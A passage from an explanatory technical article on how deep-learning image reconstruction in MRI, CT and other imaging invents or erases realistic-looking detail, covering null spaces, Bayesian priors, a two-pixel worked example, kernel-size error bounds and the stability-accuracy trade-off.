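# Hallucinations in deep-learning image reconstruction: how plausible but incorrect images arise and how they are detected

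## What reconstruction networks do and what counts as a hallucination

Image reconstruction means computing a picture from measurements. An MRI scanner records radio signals from the body, and a CT scanner records how much of an X-ray beam passes through it from many directions; a computer then works out the image. A related problem arises with telescopes, satellites and microscopes, whose raw data often look like pictures but are blurred, coarse or noisy. For decades, reconstruction relied on formulas from physics and signal processing. Over roughly the past ten years, researchers have moved much of the computation to neural networks, which learn what a finished image looks like from large collections of earlier images. The results are clean and sharp, but occasionally a network adds a lesion that the patient does not have or replaces a real one with healthy-looking tissue, and nothing in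 the picture reveals the error. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, though they disagree about which errors the term covers.

### The measurement equation

Most of the field starts from the equation y = Ax + noise, where x is the true image as a list of pixel values and y is the list of measurements. A, the forward operator, is the known rule that turns an image into measurements. For MRI, *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) builds A from three parts: the sensitivity of each receiver coil to each part of the body, a Fourier transform, and the selection of the samples that the scanner records. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, with broad ones for large shapes and fine ones for edges. An MRI scanner measures the strengths of these waves, which together are called k-space. For CT, A adds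 up how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays along each straight line from the source to the detector, an operation called the Radon transform.

Complete, low-noise measurements take longer or, in CT, require more radiation. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) explains that an MRI scanner acquires k-space line by line at a rate fixed by the hardware, so the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer lines. Long scans are uncomfortable, limit how many patients a hospital can serve, and give patients more time to move, which blurs the images. The fastMRI challenge, a public competition, asked entrants to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter and from an eighth of the usual data (acceleration factors of 4 and 8). For CT, *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025),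 a paper by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, cites the rule that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable while the image still serves its diagnostic purpose, but lower doses produce noisier data. Time is also a constraint in electron microscopy, where a cubic millimetre of brain tissue yields hundreds of terabytes of data. Spending less time on each point shortens the scan but makes the image noisier.

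An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, but a single receiver coil that records 25% of k-space supplies only 16,384 independent equations for them. The remaining 49,152 dimensions form the null space of A, the set of all image changes v for which Av = 0. Adding any such v to the true image x leaves the noise-free measurements unchanged, since A(x + v) = Ax. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, describe these components as "invisible" to the imaging system. Hospital scanners use several coils at once, and the differences between the coils recover part of what is missing. But many components then affect the data so weakly that a little noise obscures them, and Bhadra and colleagues group these with the truly invisible ones in what they call the generalized null space.

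Something other than the measurements therefore has to choose among the images that fit. In the language of probability this is the prior, p(x), which assigns a probability to every image before the scan. Bayes' rule combines it with the measurements:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

The likelihood, p(y | x), is high for images that would have produced data close to y. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each possible image given the data. Before deep learning, engineers wrote the prior by hand. They looked for the image that minimises ‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x), where the first term measures disagreement with the data, R penalises undesirable images, such as rough ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. With Gaussian noise and a suitable λ, this image has the highest posterior probability, and the penalty corresponds to −log p(x).

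A network learns its prior from training images of other people. Granstedt and colleagues write that when a scan is low-dose or undersampled, the network may make up for the lost information with prior knowledge that is not specific to the person in the scanner.

### A scanner with two pixels

A two-pixel image shows the consequences. Suppose the scanner records only the sum of the two values, without noise, and the reading is 10. Then A is the row (1 1), and (5, 5), (9, 1), (2, 8) and infinitely many other pairs fit the reading. These pairs differ by multiples of (1, −1), which make up the null space of A. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the reading at 10.

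Suppose that 90% of the training cases show healthy tissue, (5, 5), and 10% show a lesion in the first pixel, (9, 1). Both images predict the reading exactly, so their likelihoods are equal and cancel in Bayes' rule. The posterior therefore equals the prior, 0.9 for healthy tissue and 0.1 for the lesion, and the scan provides no evidence about whether the patient has a lesion.

The software must still return an image, and which one depends on the goal its designers set. A network trained to minimise squared error returns the posterior average, here 0.9 × (5, 5) + 0.1 × (9, 1) = (5.4, 4.6), because the average has the smallest expected squared distance to the possible images. A rule that picks the most likely image returns (5, 5) for every patient. A sampler, which draws an image at random from the posterior, returns (9, 1) one time in ten, whichever image is correct.

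| Rule | Output | Expected squared error | In 100 patients, 10 of them with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (5.4, 4.6) | 2.88 | the same faint contrast in all 100 |
| Most likely image | (5, 5) | 3.20 | none invented, 10 missed |
| Sampler | (5, 5) or (9, 1) | 5.76 | about 9 invented, about 9 missed |

Every output in the table adds up to 10, so comparing them with the measurement would not rule any of them out. The average has the smallest expected error but matches no real patient: its two pixels differ by 0.8, whereas they differ by 0 in healthy tissue and by 8 in the lesion. Each image from the sampler could be a real patient's, but its expected error is twice as large. More training data of the same kind would not help, because it would only make the estimates of 90% and 10% more precise. A separate reading of either pixel would show whether the lesion is present.

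### The kinds of network

The simplest design begins with a crude inversion. For MRI, the software fills in missing k-space samples with zeros and applies the inverse Fourier transform; for CT, it uses a classical formula, filtered back-projection. The resulting image has streaks, blur or overlapping copies of the anatomy. A U-Net then cleans up the image. This is a convolutional network that shrinks an image, enlarges it again and links the matching scales. Engineers train it on pairs of degraded and full-quality images, adjusting its weights until its outputs are close to the full-quality images. A plain U-Net does not compare its output with the original measurements.

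An unrolled network makes that comparison at every stage. In the version that Heckel and colleagues describe, stage t computes

x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t Aᴴ(Ax_t − y) + CNN_t(x_t).

The middle term maps the mismatch between predicted and recorded data back into image space with Aᴴ (the conjugate transpose of A) and corrects the image using a learned step size η_t. In the last term, a small convolutional network cleans up the image. Networks of this kind have been among the best performers in public MRI competitions, including the fastMRI challenge. But the correction only acts on what the scanner measured. If a change v to the image lies in the null space of A, Av is zero and the middle term has no effect on it.

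Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish reconstructions from real full-quality images. The first network, the generator, produces the reconstructions and is trained to make them harder to distinguish. This favours sharp, realistic output but does not by itself guarantee agreement with the data, so some designers have added a layer that projects the image back onto the measurements.

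Diffusion models learn from full-quality images alone. During training, the software adds noise to an image in many small steps, and the network learns to undo them. This amounts to learning the score, the direction in image space in which probability rises fastest. To reconstruct a scan, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, also adjusting the image at each step to agree better with the measured data y. The two changes are added together because, by Bayes' rule, the score of the posterior is the sum of the scores of the prior and the likelihood. One trained model can be used with several sampling patterns, and repeated runs on the same data give different images.

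These designs correspond roughly to the rules in the table. A U-Net or an unrolled network trained on squared error approximates the average. A discriminator would soon learn to reject (5.4, 4.6) because no real image has those values, so it pushes the generator towards (5, 5) or (9, 1). A diffusion model approximates the sampler.

### What the word covers

No definition of hallucination has won general acceptance. When Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature for *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, a position paper that they call the DREAM report, they found usages that contradict one another. (Nuclear medicine makes images of a radioactive tracer inside the body; PET and SPECT are its main techniques.)

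Much of the dispute over what counts as a hallucination is about structures that disappear. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, use the word for both added and missing features. Their networks, which converted one type of MRI image into another, added or removed tumours depending on the share of tumours among the training images. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, describe false positives, such as a brain tumour that appears only in the reconstruction, and false negatives, which are real details that the method washes out. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, call the two cases additive and subtractive hallucinations.

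The DREAM report limits the term "hallucination" to abnormalities or artefacts that AI fabricates and that look realistic and highly plausible but are false. If the network replaces a lesion with normal tissue, the report calls the error an "illusion", because the network has misinterpreted something that was there rather than made something up. It also classes a uniform shift in brightness as an illusion. It calls gross, dreamlike errors, such as an extra organ, "delusions".

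Additions and removals are hard to keep apart in practice. The DREAM report includes a SPECT image of the heart in which a network overestimated the tracer. Disease shows up in such scans as a patch with too little tracer, so the false signal hides a defect, and the report labels the result a false negative. Radiologists in the fastMRI challenge saw some reconstructions in which an abnormality had turned into a normal-looking fold or blood vessel of the brain, which is a removal and an addition in the same spot. There is no mathematical reason to separate the two either, since the step from (5, 5) to (9, 1) and the step back lie along the same direction in the null space.

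Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be harmful ("impactful") or benign for the task at hand. Users recognise ordinary artefacts, by contrast, and can trace them to the device. Kc and colleagues illustrate the difference in CT images. The artefacts around a metal implant are obvious to anyone who reads scans. But when an adversarially trained network enlarged a coarse CT image fourfold, it turned one continuous loop of bowel into two, and only a careful comparison with the full-resolution scan revealed the mistake. Granstedt and colleagues point out that a device that makes fewer harmful errors may therefore still do more damage if its errors are the kind that clinicians do not catch. They also acknowledge a drawback of their definition, which is that plausibility is a matter of degree and depends on the observer, so an error that is obvious to a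 specialist can still be a hallucination to a trainee.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts implausible errors as hallucinations too. Type I hallucinations are visible artefacts or unstable structures that a viewer can often spot from the reconstruction alone. Type II hallucinations are details that look reasonable but conflict with the true image. Most of what the DREAM report calls delusions would fall under Type I.

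Definitions also differ on the cause. Bhadra and colleagues attribute hallucinations to the prior. They define them as false structures that the measurements could not have produced, whichever reconstruction method introduced them, and devised "hallucination maps" to separate them from errors caused by noise or a wrong A. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, object that emphasizing the null space misses an important case. If a system measures every pixel and only adds noise, A has no null space, but a generative network that removes the noise can still invent structure. Bhadra and colleagues provide a second map for the measured part of the image, but for a pure denoiser that map is the output minus the noisy input, so it flags the noise that the network was right to remove.

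Tivnan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if a learned model has processed the data. This is convenient for measurement because images made without such a model serve as a zero point, but it puts similar-looking errors in different categories. Kc and colleagues applied their detector to a conventional method with a hand-written penalty and found hallucinated features there too.

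*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into two kinds, according to whether they agree with the data. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the measurements, so that Ax̂ ≠ Ax for the reconstruction x̂. An extrinsic hallucination satisfies Ax̂ = Ax but is still wrong. Comparing the reconstruction with the data can expose intrinsic hallucinations, but detecting extrinsic ones requires a reference image or outside knowledge. All the errors in the two-pixel example are extrinsic.

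When no true image is available, the DREAM report uses a common shortcut and calls a structure hallucinated if the measurement does not support it. In the example above, however, a reading of 10 supports the lesion no better in a patient who has it than in one who does not. The measurement does not support any detail in the null space, whether correct or false, so this test cannot distinguish between them.

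There is less disagreement about blur and noise. Jin and colleagues exclude blur, missing texture and small pixel errors from their definition of hallucination, and Tivnan and colleagues exclude blur and measurement noise from theirs. A 2025 clinical review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, likewise defines hallucination as the addition or removal of realistic-looking details and lists over-smoothing as a separate fault. The review also warns, however, that over-smoothing in one zone of the prostate can imitate a recognised sign of cancer, and that subtle findings near the edge of the gland can vanish. Similarly, the average rule shrinks the contrast from 8 to 0.8 for a patient with the lesion, which one reader may call blur and another a missing lesion.

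Here, a hallucination is a realistic-looking difference from the true object, either a false structure that the reconstruction adds or a true one that it removes. Blur, noise and artefacts that a trained reader recognises as such are not hallucinations. The definition applies to both neural networks and older methods, whether or not the image agrees with the measurements. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) use a similar description, "realistic-looking but incorrect details", in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, and also give a formal definition based on details that a method wrongly transfers from one image to another. They concede that the term remains ambiguous, because the line between a valid reconstruction and a hallucination depends on what is acceptable in a given application.

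Even experts disagree about what counts as a hallucination in the same image. Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues take 0.60 as the usual minimum for reliable labels.

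## Estimating how much the measurements leave undecided

Some of the error in a reconstruction comes from the network and some from the scan, which in the two-pixel example could not show whether the patient had the lesion. The scan's share depends only on the forward operator, the noise and the range of possible patient images, so engineers can try to estimate it before they choose or train a network. Every method must make at least this much error on at least some images. If that is too much for the task, engineers need more or different measurements, because a better network will not help.

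### The half-kernel bound

Let M be the set of all realistic images, and suppose that the norm of the noise never exceeds ε. (The norm, written ‖·‖, measures the size of an image or of a set of data, usually as the square root of the sum of the squared values.) The feasible set of a measurement y contains every realistic image that could have produced it:

F_y = {x in M : ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε}.

The diameter of the set of realistic images consistent with a measurement is the distance between the two members that are farthest apart. The kernel size is the largest such diameter over all measurements, or equivalently the largest distance between two realistic images x and x′ for which Ax + e = Ax′ + e′ with some permitted noise e and e′. Each noise term can contribute up to ε, so two images can share a measurement whenever ‖A(x − x′)‖ ≤ 2ε.

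The kernel size can be small even when the null space, also called the kernel, is large. If no two realistic images differed by an element of the null space, the kernel size without noise would be zero, and perfect reconstruction would be possible in principle.

The kernel size limits every method, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that x and x′ can both produce y. The method receives only y and returns some image x̂. By the triangle inequality,

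‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x′‖,

so at least one of the two errors on the right is half of ‖x − x′‖ or more. Applied to the pair that is farthest apart, this gives a worst-case error of at least half the kernel size. Drawing x̂ at random does not help, because the inequality holds for every draw.

In *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023), Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues prove the bound for non-linear scanners and general measures of distance. They note that the same quantity appears under other names in older work on optimal recovery, the mathematical study of the best possible reconstruction from limited data. They also prove that the best method has a worst-case error no larger than the full kernel size. With a linear scanner, this follows because a method could return any member of the feasible set, which also contains the true image.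 The best choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the set, because this point minimises the greatest distance to any member.

In the two-pixel example, the feasible set for a reading of 10 consists of (5, 5) and (9, 1). These images are √32 ≈ 5.66 apart, so any method has an error of at least half that distance, 2.83, for some patient. The image halfway between them, (7, 3), has an error of 2.83 for both kinds of patient, but it matches no patient and shows half the contrast of a lesion. The posterior average, (5.4, 4.6), has a smaller expected error, but its error is 5.09 when the lesion is present. With more than two candidates, even the best method may not reach the lower bound. For example, if three feasible images are each 1 apart, the centre of their triangle is 0.58 from each, while the lower bound is 0.5.

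### Why accuracy costs stability

Few changes to a real image are completely invisible to the scanner. Most leave a faint trace in the data, and a network could in principle learn to amplify it. How far it can go depends on its Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the data that caused it. If the data from x and x′ differ by ‖A(x − x′)‖, the two outputs can differ by at most L times as much. The errors on the two images, a and b, have to make up the rest:

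a + b ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − L‖A(x − x′)‖.

In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method must be unstable if it accurately recovers two clearly different images whose data nearly coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that two images differ only by a tumour with a norm of 0.4, and that the tumour changes the data by only 0.005566. If a method recovers both images to within 0.005566, its outputs differ by at least 0.4 − 2 × 0.005566 = 0.388868. That is about 70 times the difference in the data, so the method must amplify some small changes in the data about seventyfold. A more stable method must be less accurate. If it amplifies changes in the data at most tenfold, its errors on the two images add up to at least 0.344, so it misses one of them by at least 0.172, which is 43% of the tumour's norm.

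Such amplification leads to false positives and false negatives. Adding the perturbation e = A(x′ − x), whose norm is 0.005566, to the data from the healthy image x gives exactly the data that the tumour would have produced. Because the method recovers x′ well, it then displays a tumour. Subtracting e from the tumour patient's data makes the method display healthy tissue. The theorem also covers inconsistent methods, which recover one image well but fail on another with nearly the same data. These methods are unstable for the same reason.

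It is less clear how often such a perturbation would arise by chance. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the harmful perturbations fill a small ball around e, so random noise that can take any value causes the error with a probability above zero. For Gaussian noise with a suitable small, non-zero mean, the probability can be arbitrarily close to 1. They conclude that hallucinations "are not rare events". This conclusion is stronger than the theorem, since a probability above zero may still be tiny, and they acknowledge that the shifted-mean result does not specify how small the variance of the noise has to be. They also show that a trained MRI network erased a feature under ordinary zero-mean noise, but such evidence concerns particular networks rather than the limits of the scan.

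The trade-off can also arise without a null space. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper (*SIAM Review*, 2025), Gottschling and colleagues also apply their results to ill-conditioned operators, which record everything but some changes only very weakly. In *To be or not to be stable, that is the question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analyse the same trade-off for imaging problems that have enough measurements but amplify noise.

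Under some conditions, the theorem does not apply to older methods. Compressed sensing, for example, assumes that a few building blocks describe each image well. If any two clearly different images of that kind give clearly different scan data, the pair that the theorem requires does not exist. Gottschling and colleagues explain that the theory then protects against this type of hallucination. The protection comes from the narrow choice of M, so it extends only to patients whose images fit the assumption.

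### How a detail moves from one image to another

A stable method can also hallucinate. In a further theorem, Gottschling and colleagues consider a method that recovers a single image x + d well, where d is a detail that the scanner barely registers. Suppose the measurement of d has a norm of at most δ and the method recovers x + d to within δ. Then, for any noise of norm up to δ, the data from x alone produce an output within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d, because the two sets of data differ by at most 2δ and a stable method gives similar outputs for similar data. For the tumour above, a method with L = 10 that had learned to recover the tumour image to within 0.005566 would produce an image within 0.117 of it from the healthy patient's data. Since the tumour has a norm of 0.4, the healthy patient's image would contain most of the tumour.

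Researchers demonstrated the effect by planting details in training images. One network was trained to reconstruct a brain scan sampled at 20% of k-space. The scan contained a Mickey Mouse shape lying in the null space and a drawing of a thumb that was clearly visible in the data. Given scans without either detail, the network added the shape. It did not add the thumb, because the thumb's absence was clear from the data. In a CT version with 50 viewing angles, a network trained on an image containing the letters "SIAM" added them to an image without them. The same theorem applies to lesions, which are much harder to notice than a planted cartoon.

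The theorem requires the method to perform well on only one image. Another result in the same paper concerns methods with small errors on a whole training set. For such a method, there are infinitely many larger collections of images, each containing the training set, on which the method hallucinates with high probability. The result does not show that the scans of a hospital's patients form such a collection.

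Iagaru and colleagues turn this mechanism, which they call detail transfer, into a definition of hallucination. Their methods may return either one image or a set of images, and they measure the error of a set by its farthest member. A method hallucinates a detail d of size η on the true image x, for a given range of noise, if three conditions hold:

- the image with the false detail, x + d, is realistic;
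- for all noise in the range, the output is within η of x + d and at least η away from x;
- for at least one noise pattern in the range, the output is x + d itself or includes it.

Despite its name, the hallucination size η is a threshold for closeness, not the norm of the detail. If the definition holds with a small η and a large d, the output is close to the false image and far from the true one.

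A data-consistent method, whose output always agrees with the measurements to within the noise, can transfer only details that barely change the measurements. Suppose it returns x + d for data y that came from x, with noise of norm below ε. Then y is within ε of Ax, and data consistency puts it within ε of A(x + d) as well, so ‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε. The tumour in the example meets this condition only if ε is at least 0.0028. Below that noise limit, a data-consistent method could neither add the tumour nor remove it. If the output is also realistic, it belongs to the same feasible set as the true image, so the error cannot exceed the diameter of that set.

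Iagaru and colleagues also prove that, when η is at most half the norm of d, such a method hallucinates d on x if and only if it is too accurate on x + d. This means that its error on x + d stays within η for the corresponding noise and is zero for at least one noise pattern. The equivalence holds because the same measurement y can be read as x plus noise e, or as x + d plus noise e − Ad, and the method cannot distinguish the two. Engineers can use this result by simulating scans of a known image and measuring the method's accuracy on it. If a realistic partner image would give nearly the same data, high accuracy on the known image implies a hallucination on the partner.

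Some hallucinations are then unavoidable. Iagaru and colleagues consider a measurement y whose feasible set has a diameter greater than 2η, and a method whose outputs are all realistic. They show that either of two properties guarantees detail transfer of size η. One is excessive stability, where no permitted noise moves the output farther than η from some fixed image z that the method returns for y. The other is data consistency combined with a concentrated output, where the images that the method returns for y are all within η of one another. In both cases, the method's outputs for y all lie within η of a single image z. Because the feasible set has a diameter greater than 2η, at least one member x lies farther than η from z. If x is the true image, the method shows z instead, and the difference z − x is the hallucinated detail. Iagaru and colleagues describe the transferred details as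 small, but only relative to the feasible set, and in this argument the detail is at least half the set's diameter.

Engineers often add random noise to the training data so that a network becomes less sensitive to noise in use. This makes the output steadier, but the problem remains because excessive stability is one of the two properties that guarantee a hallucination. The feasible set also stays the same, since it depends on the scan. Iagaru and colleagues note that adding noise may still help indirectly, by making the network less accurate. A network that returns a blurred compromise such as (7, 3) no longer closely reproduces either (5, 5) or (9, 1), and it falls outside the theorem, which assumes realistic outputs.

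A method can also escape by returning a wide enough set of images. For a reading of 10, it could return both (5, 5) and (9, 1). Its output then has the same diameter as the feasible set, so the concentration condition fails, and the reader learns that the scan does not determine whether there is a lesion. Running a sampler once is not enough, because a single image has a diameter of zero. The wide set does not improve accuracy, since for either patient its farthest member is 5.66 from the truth, twice the error of (7, 3). A set could also meet the width requirement with images that differ only in texture and all lack the lesion.

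### Searching a dataset for images that fit

These results are useful in practice only if someone can estimate how wide the feasible sets are. Nobody can list all realistic images, so Iagaru and colleagues use a dataset instead. Their algorithm applies the forward operator to every image in the dataset and, for each measurement y of interest, keeps the images whose predicted data agree with y to within the noise. It then computes the distances between these images and reports the largest. For a new scan, it can also display the two images farthest apart so an expert can judge whether the difference matters.

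The estimated diameter depends on how the distance between images is defined. An average over the whole image hides a small lesion, so the method measures differences within a chosen region instead. The estimated diameter cannot exceed the true one, because a dataset contains only some of the realistic images. Half the estimate is therefore a valid lower limit on the worst-case error. The estimate approaches the true value as the dataset grows, provided that the sampling can reach every part of M and that the distance covers the whole image. A small estimate may just mean that the dataset is missing the relevant image. If no image in the dataset fits the new scan, the search produces no estimate.

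Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The forward operator blurred each 28 by 28 pixel image and reduced it to 12 by 12. They trained the same super-resolution network three times, with noise of norm 0, 0.3 and 0.6 added to the reduced images. The highest noise level was small compared with the norm of a typical image, but it exceeded the distance between the closest pairs of reduced images, which were 0.2 to 0.4 apart. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data to imitate a training set that does not cover every case, and inspected the first 100 test reconstructions by eye.

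Without noise, no two training images gave exactly the same small image, so the estimated kernel size was zero. The network did not hallucinate in any of the 100 test cases and even reconstructed the three digits it had never seen. As the noise rose to 0.3 and then 0.6, the estimated kernel size grew and the network hallucinated in more cases. In one case at the highest noise level, it reconstructed a 4 as a 9. Iagaru and colleagues then made 50 copies of the data predicted from that 9, each with fresh noise, and the network's output for every copy was closer to the 9 than to the 4. All 50 outputs were consistent with the data.

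The experiment supports the predicted trend, but it used only one network design and three noise levels. The kernel size of zero describes the 60,000 training images rather than handwriting in general. The small images supply 144 values for 784 unknown pixels, so the null space has at least 640 dimensions, and a larger collection of handwriting might well contain two digits that differ only within that space.

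The search failed for MRI. Iagaru and colleagues tried it on more than 16,500 brain slices from the fastMRI collection, with simulated single-coil scans at an acceleration factor of 8. They did not know the right noise level, so they took the pairs of slices with the most similar data and checked whether noise could explain the remaining difference. It could not, because when a trained U-Net reconstructed both slices in a pair, each reconstruction showed details that belonged to only one of them. The feasible sets could still be wide, since different people's brains differ in many visible ways and a dataset is unlikely to contain the same brain both with and without a lesion. The team had to create such pairs by pasting details into existing scans.

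The search worked better on satellite images. Iagaru and colleagues cut 179 pairs of sharp and coarse images from the Sentinel-2 satellites into more than 160,000 small patches, many of which had nearly identical coarse versions. They could do this because each coarse pixel depends only on nearby fine pixels. In MRI, every k-space sample depends on the whole slice, so the data can't be divided into patches in the same way. For the satellite patches, the worst-case errors of a diffusion model came close to half the estimated diameters, which suggests that the model was returning something near the centre of each feasible set rather than a sharp image. A geographer might rule out some of the alternatives, such as farmland in the middle of a forest, even though they fit the coarse image.

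### Worst cases and typical patients

The farmland points to a common objection to worst-case bounds, which is that a single strange pair of images can determine the kernel size, however rare both of them are. A hospital may care more about the error on the patients it usually sees. Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, respond with a bound on the average error. They collect several feasible images for each of many measurements and compute the average distance between images that share a measurement. With squared distances, the average kernel size is

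(average of ‖x − x′‖² over such pairs)^{1/2}.

No method can have a root-mean-square error on the collected images below half the average kernel size. The proof again uses the triangle inequality, with an average in place of a maximum. The best method's error is at most the average kernel size.

In the two-pixel example, two random draws from the posterior differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and when they differ, their squared distance is 32. The average kernel size is therefore √(0.18 × 32) = √5.76 = 2.40, so the best possible root-mean-square error is between 1.20 and 2.40. The posterior average has an error of √2.88 ≈ 1.70.

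Gottschling and colleagues computed the bound for a form of microscopy that locates single glowing particles. They simulated four set-ups, ranging from a bright particle on a dark background (A1) to a faint one on a bright background (A4). For each set-up, they used 25 noisy images and generated 1,501 feasible solutions per image. The table gives errors in the particle's position, in nanometres.

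| Set-up | Half the average kernel size | Error of the average position | Error of the most probable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.86 | 2.63 | 3.61 |
| A2 | 2.81 | 3.97 | 5.09 |
| A3 | 4.45 | 6.30 | 9.32 |
| A4 | 8.23 | 11.64 | 16.92 |

The error of the average position is about 1.41 times the lower limit in every row. This gap comes from using squared error, and a better estimator would not close it. The mean squared distance between two independent draws is twice their variance, so with many samples the best error is always √2 times the lower limit, which is half the average kernel size. The most probable position has a larger error in every row, and for A3 and A4 its error exceeds the full average kernel size. Changing the measurement from A4 to A1 reduces the error of the average position by more than any change of estimator in the table does.

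Generating feasible solutions is harder for large images, so the same paper offers a shortcut for linear scanners. It reverses the sign of each image's null-space component and treats the result as a second feasible image. The average norm of the null-space component is then the lower limit on the average error. For fourfold super-resolution of 119 satellite images, the limit was 144.92. When the second images were added to the set, the error was 161.43 for bicubic interpolation, a simple formula with no learning, and 184.07 for a diffusion model. Bicubic interpolation was within 11% of the limit, so a network could reduce this error only slightly further, though it might produce sharper images.

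The shortcut assumes that the reversed images are realistic, which Gottschling and colleagues checked by looking at them. The assumption fails in the two-pixel example, because reversing (9, 1) gives (1, 9), a lesion in the second pixel that none of the training patients had. The general bound has a similar weakness, because it holds exactly for the images collected, but whether it applies to future patients depends on how well those images represent them. If a generative network supplies the feasible images, gaps in what the network learned carry over to the estimate.

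An average can also hide large errors for the patients who matter most. Suppose the lesion in the two-pixel example occurs in one patient in a thousand instead of one in ten. The average kernel size drops from 2.40 to 0.25, and the posterior average becomes almost exactly (5, 5). The scan is now about ten times better by the average measure, but the error for the patient with the lesion is 5.65, slightly more than before. The worst-case kernel size stays at 5.66. The average may be the right measure for a satellite map of crop yields, but for a scan meant to find rare disease, the worst case is closer to what the doctor needs to know, especially if the distance is computed only over the region where the disease would appear.

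The worst case is more open to criticism in its treatment of noise. A fixed limit ε restricts only the total size of the noise, so the noise can take any pattern, including one that exactly imitates or cancels a tumour. Real noise spreads over all the measurements. Suppose that a scan has 16,384 measured values and random noise with a total norm of about 0.07. Each value then fluctuates by about 0.00055, and so does the part of the noise that lies along the tumour's pattern. The tumour's measurement, at 0.005566, is about ten times as large. By the rule ‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε, the images with and without the tumour are both feasible, so the scan cannot distinguish them. Yet a statistical test given both images in advance would tell them apart almost every time. In practice no one has the two candidates in advance, and a faint signal that is easy to detect when its exact shape is known can be much harder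 to find when its shape and position are unknown.

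## How U-Nets and adversarially trained networks come to invent or erase detail

The image a network returns depends on the loss (the score that training minimises), the training images and the design of the network. The feasible set only limits how accurate that image can be. Some combinations of loss, training images and design fade a rare lesion until it is invisible, and others produce a sharp lesion in the image of a patient who has none.

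### Why squared error leads to an average

Let f(y) be the network's output for the measurement y. Training on squared error adjusts f to minimise the average of ‖f(y) − x‖² over pairs of a true image x and its measurement. Suppose for now that there are unlimited training pairs and that the network can represent any function, so that it can fit its output for each y separately. Let m(y) be the posterior average, the mean of all images that could have produced y, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Writing f(y) − x as (f(y) − m(y)) + (m(y) − x) and expanding the square gives

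E[‖f(y) − x‖² | y] = ‖f(y) − m(y)‖² + E[‖m(y) − x‖² | y],

where E[… | y] is the average over the images that could have produced y. The cross term is zero because m(y) − x averages to zero. The last term does not depend on the network, so the loss is smallest when f(y) = m(y).

If a detail has posterior probability p and the rest of the image is certain, m(y) shows the detail at a fraction p of its true contrast. A lesion found in 1% of patients with the same data appears at 1% of its contrast, too faint for anyone to notice. The same averaging can invent structure. If 95% of these patients have a particular blood vessel, the 5% without it get an image that shows it at 95% of its normal contrast.

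Some networks minimise the absolute error instead, so each pixel tends towards the median of its possible values rather than the mean. A detail then disappears entirely if its probability is below one half and appears at full contrast if it is above.

Arndt, Dittmer and colleagues (2023) show in *Bayesian view on the training of invertible residual networks* that, as the noise becomes very small, the average becomes the sum of the image component that the data fix and the average null-space component of all images that share this fixed component. For a reading of 10 in the two-pixel example, the fixed component is (5, 5) and the average null-space component is 0.1 × (4, −4), so the average is (5.4, 4.6). Training therefore teaches a network which unrecorded details usually accompany the recorded ones. If a scan records the broad outline of a brain but not its finest folds, the network fills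 in the folds that usually go with that outline.

With noise, the change from fixed to undecided is gradual. Take a single image component with value x, which the scanner records as y = gx + noise, where the gain g is the strength of the recording. Arndt and colleagues derive the best straight-line estimate of such a component, assuming that the components are independent. When their limits on the network's slope do not interfere, it amounts to

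output = w(y/g) + (1 − w)μ, with w = g²Var(x) / (g²Var(x) + Var(noise)).

Here μ is the component's average in the training images, and y/g is its value estimated from the data alone. If the recorded signal and the noise have equal variance, w is one half and the output lies midway between μ and y/g. As g approaches zero, the output approaches the training average for every patient.

The average in the two-pixel example matched no real patient, and larger images show the same problem. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), averaging turned noisy pictures of black-and-white handwritten digits into blurry ones.

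The effect also appears in CT. Adler and Öktem (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, simulated scans at 2% of the normal radiation dose and estimated the posterior average with neural networks. The resulting image was very smooth but still showed a dark spot in a cancer patient's liver, which the normal-dose image confirmed, though with less contrast than it really had. Adler and Öktem attribute the loss of contrast to a prior that favours uniform regions, and expect this loss to shrink as the noise falls.

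### How averaging networks still produce sharp errors

A posterior average can be sharp but wrong. It is blurred only where the plausible images differ, so if nearly all of them contain the same brain fold, the average shows that fold sharply, even for a patient who lacks it. The sharpness reflects similarity among the training images and is not evidence that this patient's data support the fold.

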